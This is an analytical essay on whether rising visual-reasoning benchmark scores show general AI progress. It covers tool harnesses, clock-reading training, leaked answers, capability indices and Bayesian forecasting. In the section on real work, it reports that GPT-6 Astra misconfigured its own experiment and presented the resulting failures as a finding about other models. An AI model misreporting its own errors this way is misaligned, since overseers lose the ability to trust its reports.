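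Gains from a better general model should carry over most widely to other tasks. But outsiders don't know what Anthropic or OpenAI changed in training. Anthropic may have added a large amount of spatial data to Claude Opus 5.5, for example. Outsiders therefore need evidence from unrelated tests to conclude that a model improved in general.

### Tools for a closer look

Guo and colleagues tested four models on 388 of the questions with tools for working on the images. Two Claude models ran in Claude Code and gained 16.5 and 20.5 points. Two OpenAI models ran in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, and gained 4.9 and 7.5 points. Astra in Codex scored highest, at 59.3%. Claude Fable 5.1 was less than two points behind it with tools, although it trails Astra by 13 points on the full test without them.

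The two harnesses differ in how much the models think and how many steps they take, as well as in their tools. In Claude Code, the models wrote over 42,000 thinking tokens per question, at least 12 times their usual amount, and typically took 57 to 72 steps. In Codex, they did at most about twice their usual thinking and took 14 to 18 steps. The five-to-eight-point gain in Codex is therefore a better estimate of what tools alone add. The larger gains in Claude Code came with both tools and much more thinking, but thinking alone probably wouldn't have produced them, because Claude Opus 5.5 gained very little from a higher effort setting.

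Tools helped most where the answer depended on something visible but easy to miss. Pooled over the four models, the score rose from 34% to 65% on recognising patterns and from 35% to 55% on reconstructing past events, but by only five points on judging what someone could reach. The tools corrected 24% of the errors in which a model had mistaken an overlap in the picture for alignment in space, but about as many new errors of this kind appeared, so the total hardly fell. Errors about who can see what increased from 22 to 27. In some runs the model began with a correct reading and then abandoned it while reasoning. Failed runs were longer than successful ones (a median of 81 steps against 67).

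This kind of gain should carry over to other tasks where the model misses small details in the picture, such as small print or items on crowded shelves. On ZeroBench, for example, Python roughly doubled the leading models' scores. The gain should not carry over to judging depth, or to products that don't give the model any tools.

### A changed harness

In July 2026, OpenAI ran the cleanest experiment on the harness. It nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games without changing the model, by preserving its reasoning and compressing its history. These settings should help with any long task in which a model has to remember what it has worked out. But customers who already used them had the benefit before the score rose, so for them the higher score reflected an existing ability. A forecaster should count such a gain once and not project it as a trend.

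Evidence about wider capability has the same problem. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video animation, and human judges decide whether the work is at least as good as a paid professional's. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%. The newer models also ran with stronger supporting software, so the rise overstates how much the models themselves improved.

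### Training on the task itself

Clock reading shows how far narrow training can change a score. *It's Time to Get It Right* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents TickTockVQA, a dataset of 12,483 pictures of analogue clocks in real scenes, each labelled with the time by hand. The training set has 7,236 pictures and the test set has 5,247. The two sets come from different image collections so that a model could not succeed by recognising pictures it had trained on. An answer counts as correct if the hour is right and the minute is within two of the true one. Random guessing would be correct about 0.7% of the time.

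The researchers trained three small, freely downloadable models. The last column shows the results after a second round of training meant to correct one mistake, confusing the hour hand with the minute hand.

| Model | Before training | Trained on computer-drawn clocks | Trained on clock photographs | With hand-confusion training added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) | 1.4% | 22.1% | 45.8% | 46.2% |
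| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 2.1% | not reported | 34.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) | 6.0% | 16.1% | 20.3% | 23.1% |

Llama gained 44 points from training on the photographs alone. A full training run took about eight hours on eight graphics cards. If Llama had been the best model on a public leaderboard, a forecaster would have recorded a jump caused by a few thousand labelled pictures.

In the second round, Choi and colleagues gave the model pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. For clocks the model already read correctly, the wrong answer was the time someone would read if they swapped the hour and minute hands. At 3:30, for example, the hour hand is 105 degrees from the top and the minute hand is at 180, so someone who swaps them reads 6:18. For the other clocks, the wrong answer was the model's own mistake. The extra gain was small, between 0.4 and 2.7 points.

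The type of training data mattered more than the quantity. Training Qwen on 100,000 computer-drawn clocks instead of 12,000 raised its accuracy from about 7% to 18%, but using a million hardly raised it further. Training on 7,236 photographs helped more than training on a million drawings.

The trained Llama model's new skill carried over unevenly, even among clocks. It correctly read 63% of clocks in graphics and illustrations but only 28% of wristwatches. It read 48% of faces with ordinary numerals and 36% of faces with none, which suggests that it relied partly on the numerals instead of the angles of the hands. These scores are all for clocks, so they don't show whether the model also improved at reading maps or judging gaps. But since its accuracy was 12 points lower on faces without numerals, large gains on unrelated pictures seem unlikely.

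Targeted training may explain why an Alibaba model beat far more capable rivals on ClockBench. Alibaba may have included more clocks in its training data, though nobody outside the company can confirm this. Frontier developers could do the same for any visual test their models did badly on, and the resulting jump would be real on that task but almost no evidence of wider improvement.

### Leaked and corrected questions

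A model that has seen the questions and answers during training may remember them. If it remembers a share *L* of the questions, chosen at random, and would otherwise score *s*, the leak adds:

gain = L × (1 − s)

Astra scores 53.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense. If one question in five leaked, its score would rise by about nine points. For the score to jump 30 points without any improvement in the model, about 65% of the questions would have to leak and the model would have to remember all of them.

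The run without pictures, in which Guo and colleagues told Astra not to guess, also tests for memorisation. Astra scored 6.6%, and a model that had memorised many of the answers would have scored much higher. The photographs and videos come from public collections such as Wikimedia Commons, so models may well have seen some of them before, but the questions were new. Because the dataset is now online, this evidence against memorisation applies only to models trained before its release. Testers could repeat the run on each new record-holder, and a score of 20% or 30% without pictures would be a clear warning.

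Corrections to the answer key can also raise scores. Faulty tests are common enough for this to matter. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Epoch AI's latest reviews rated three benchmarks "Flawed" and one "Verified", and that four others did not provide enough information for a verdict. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, people agreed with the answer key on 93.1% of the questions. If people who see a picture clearly would reject a wrong answer, at most about 7% of the key's answers can be wrong, and correcting them could not produce a jump.

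A correction is easy to detect because it also raises the scores of old models, as a change of scale apparently did on ClockBench. Rerunning one old model whenever a new model sets a record would catch most changes in scoring or harness. Neither leaks nor corrections make a model better at other tasks.

### Evidence that scores rise together

Scores on very different tests tend to rise together, though visual jumps would not be evidence of general capability if most of them came from clock photographs and leaked answers. The Epoch Capabilities Index depends on scores rising together, and its predictions explained 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. Ho and colleagues compare the index to a chess rating, which predicts games between players who have never met.

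Two Anthropic models illustrate the pattern. Claude Fable 5 belongs to a more capable line than Claude Opus 4.8, and it did better on four tests that have little in common:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision, with Python | 81.2% | 90.5% | 0.79 |
| Remote Labor Index | 8.3% | 15.8% | 0.73 |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 23.5% | 34.5% | 0.54 |
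| ZeroBench, pass@5, no tools | 17% | 23% | 0.38 |

Scores on freelance work and on BabyVision's children's picture puzzles rose by nearly the same amount. Someone who saw only the BabyVision scores would have correctly expected the newer model to produce better drawings and animations.

Humanity's Sixth Sense also follows the index closely for the three models with published index values from the time of Astra's launch. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives values of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for Astra. They score 30.0%, 40.8% and 53.6% on the visual test. An S-curve drawn through the first and last scores predicts 41.3% for the middle model, half a point above its actual score. The curve's slope is 0.25, a little steeper than the original ARC-AGI's. With only three models, the fit may be luck, but it is what one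 would expect if general capability were driving the visual score.

Other abilities also rose quickly in the months when visual reasoning scores jumped. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

This evidence shows only that visual scores and general capability tend to rise at the same time. To be useful for forecasting, a jump in visual scores would have to come before the rise in general capability, or reveal an improvement that the index had missed.

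### Evidence that they come apart

GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted harness but failed nearly half of Humanity's Sixth Sense. Both results are consistent with a single scale of capability, because one test may be easier for models than the other.

Models that tie on the index are a better check. In October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both stood at 166. They scored 55.4% and 40.8% on Humanity's Sixth Sense. Scores change quickly in the middle of the S-curve, so with the slope of 0.25, this gap of almost 15 points corresponds to 2.4 index points, or about two months of progress at the usual pace. The index is therefore off by a modest amount for these models, less than the percentages suggest.

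The largest recorded jump in a visual reasoning score came between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, when the score on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. If ARC-AGI-3 scores rose with the capability index at the same rate as original ARC-AGI scores, a gain that large would correspond to about 14 index points, or a full year of progress. The index rose by four points, less than a third of that. The normal trend would have added 2.6 points in the 69 days between the two releases, so wider capability may have risen slightly faster than usual.

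Even the difference between 4 and 2.6 is doubtful. Epoch AI put Astra at 166 at launch and 169 by November, a three-point revision that is larger than the supposed acceleration. The evidence for a speed-up is somewhat better over a longer period. The top score rose about 20 points, from 154 in December 2025 to 174 in November 2026, while the earlier trend implied a rise of 14 to 16. Revisions could explain part of that excess too. Ho and colleagues found that their method needed two to three months to detect a doubling of the pace in simulated data, so a doubling that began with Astra's release in September would only just be detectable by December.

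Averages can also hide uneven progress. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. In mid-2026, frontier models also still made mistakes on simple tasks, such as manipulating strings of characters or drawing a dog with five legs, and no model was best at every kind.

### Real work and robustness

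Epoch AI's staff also tested six models on tasks from their own jobs, such as designing a graphic and planning a research project, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

Even so, none of the work was usable without changes. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported this as a major finding about those models instead of a fault in its own setup. Models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. Epoch AI dropped one task, making a basic chart, from the test because models had already mastered it, and now partly automates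 that task. The remaining tasks are therefore partly selected for being ones that models can't yet do.

A November update with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for first place on the index, but Claude Fable 5.2 led by 17 points on Epoch AI's tasks. The tie on the index would have been misleading for anyone choosing a model for research work.

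Whether a visual test would have been a better predictor of real work depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its adapted harness, but it did worse than Claude Fable 5.2 at real work. On the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 led by 81.2% to 70.3%, which matches the work results. With only two models, a test would pick the better one half the time by chance, so either result is weak evidence of how well the test predicts real work.

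Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, made a prediction that these results can test. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), on the day of the model's launch, he expected it to have many problems on open-ended real-world tasks and to do best in areas where a computer can check the answer. He called Astra impressive and probably a genuine advance, but said the key question was how robust the new ability is. He rejected the claim by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that Astra was artificial general intelligence. He felt vindicated by the model's compact symbolic notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games, because he has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He stressed that this was a very tentative first reaction.

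The next two months went largely as he expected. Astra led in mathematics, struggled with open-ended research and scored far below people on questions about everyday scenes. His point about symbols may also help explain where the ability carries over. A game on a grid of coloured cells is easy to write down as symbols, but with a photograph of a library shelf, the hard part is converting the picture into correct symbols. Models often fail at this step on Humanity's Sixth Sense. If that is right, the ability behind Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score should help with code and spreadsheets more than with photographs.

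Marcus is less convincing on the pace of change. Models can have "problems on open-ended tasks" and still improve rapidly on them, and the Remote Labor Index suggests that there was some rapid improvement.

### How much a low score should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that general AI progress will speed up sharply next year. Then someone publishes a visual test on which people score 93% and the best model scores 54%. Bayes' rule says how far the forecast should move:

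new odds = old odds × P(such a test exists, if a speed-up is coming) / P(such a test exists, if not)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A chance of 20% is odds of 0.25. These illustrative numbers show how much depends on how common such tests are in ordinary times:

| Such a test exists before a speed-up | Such a test exists at other times | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a speed-up after seeing one |
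|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 20.5% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 43% |

The history of these tests looks most like the first row. On 1 January of every year from 2020 to 2026, there was at least one test that people could do and models could not. The original ARC-AGI puzzles were such a test from 2019 until the end of 2024. At the start of 2025, the best model score on SimpleBench, a text test, had recently been 42%. ClockBench and ARC-AGI-2 were available by the start of 2026, and BabyVision appeared that January.

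If Epoch AI's estimate is right, general progress sped up noticeably in only one of those years, 2024. The other six also started with such a test. Applying Laplace's rule to six out of six gives an estimated 7/8, or 87.5%, chance that a year without a speed-up starts with one. The chance for a year with a speed-up can't exceed 100%, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.875, or 1.14. That would raise a 20% forecast to no more than about 22%.

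People design these tests to find whatever models can't yet do. As long as any weakness remains, a determined designer will probably find it, whether progress is about to speed up or stall. A year in which designers tried hard and found no weakness would be much more informative than one in which they found another.

The size of the lag would be useful evidence only if it were larger before speed-ups than at other times, and nobody has kept the records to check. If models are brilliant at mathematics but can't read a clock, a single fixable weakness could be holding them back, and fixing it could greatly improve their abilities at once. However, models lagged at clocks and at ZeroBench's exact counting throughout 2025 and the first half of 2026, while Astra arrived with record mathematics scores and no general leap.

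A low score matters for predicting a jump on the same test because it leaves room for one. Among tests with enough room, though, the starting score hardly helps predict how quickly scores will rise. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3 both began at or near zero, but only ARC-AGI-3 jumped in its first year.

### Early movement off the floor

The first few points gained on a test should be more informative than the low starting score, because they show how fast scores are rising. Suppose the best score on each of two tests is 2%, and six months later it is 8% on test A and 3% on test B. If log-odds keep rising at the same rate on each test, a year after that the best score will be 61% on test A and about 7% on test B.

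Bayes' rule can express this as well. Suppose 40% of low-scoring tests jump in the following year, and that early movement like test A's comes before 70% of jumps but also occurs on 20% of the tests that don't jump. The likelihood ratio is 3.5, and seeing the movement raises the chance of a jump from 40% to 70%. Seeing no movement lowers it to 20%. These figures are also invented, and the actual record is short and mixed:

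| Test | Early movement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% to 5% in four years | 75.7% within months, from a new reasoning method |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5% to 30.2% in four months | 62.7% two months later |
| ZeroBench, no tools | 0% to 9% (pass@1) in a year | pass@5 rose only from 19% to 23% in the next five months |
| ClockBench | 13.3% to 39.4% in the first weeks | about 50% after seven months |

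Early score changes supported the right forecast for ARC-AGI-3 and ZeroBench but the wrong one for ClockBench and ARC-AGI-1. Plotting ClockBench scores by each model's release date would have shown a gentler slope and prevented that error. The ARC-AGI-1 error was unavoidable because the older models' scores gave no sign of the new method.

Scores on small tests are imprecise. On 100 questions, a score of 8% is compatible with a true rate from about 3.5% to 15%, and a score of 2% with a true rate up to 7%. A forecaster could easily mistake test B for test A. Using several hundred questions, or easier subquestions like ZeroBench's, would help more than waiting another year for the main score to change.

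An early rise in a score also doesn't show what caused it. Llama's clock-reading score began rising from its lowest level within a day of training, but that was not evidence about the next generation of models. A forecaster could use early gains as evidence about wider capability only if they appeared on several unrelated tests at once, with the harness unchanged. If one new model did much better at reading clocks, at ZeroBench without tools and at judging what fits on a shelf, special training on any one of those tasks could not explain all three gains.
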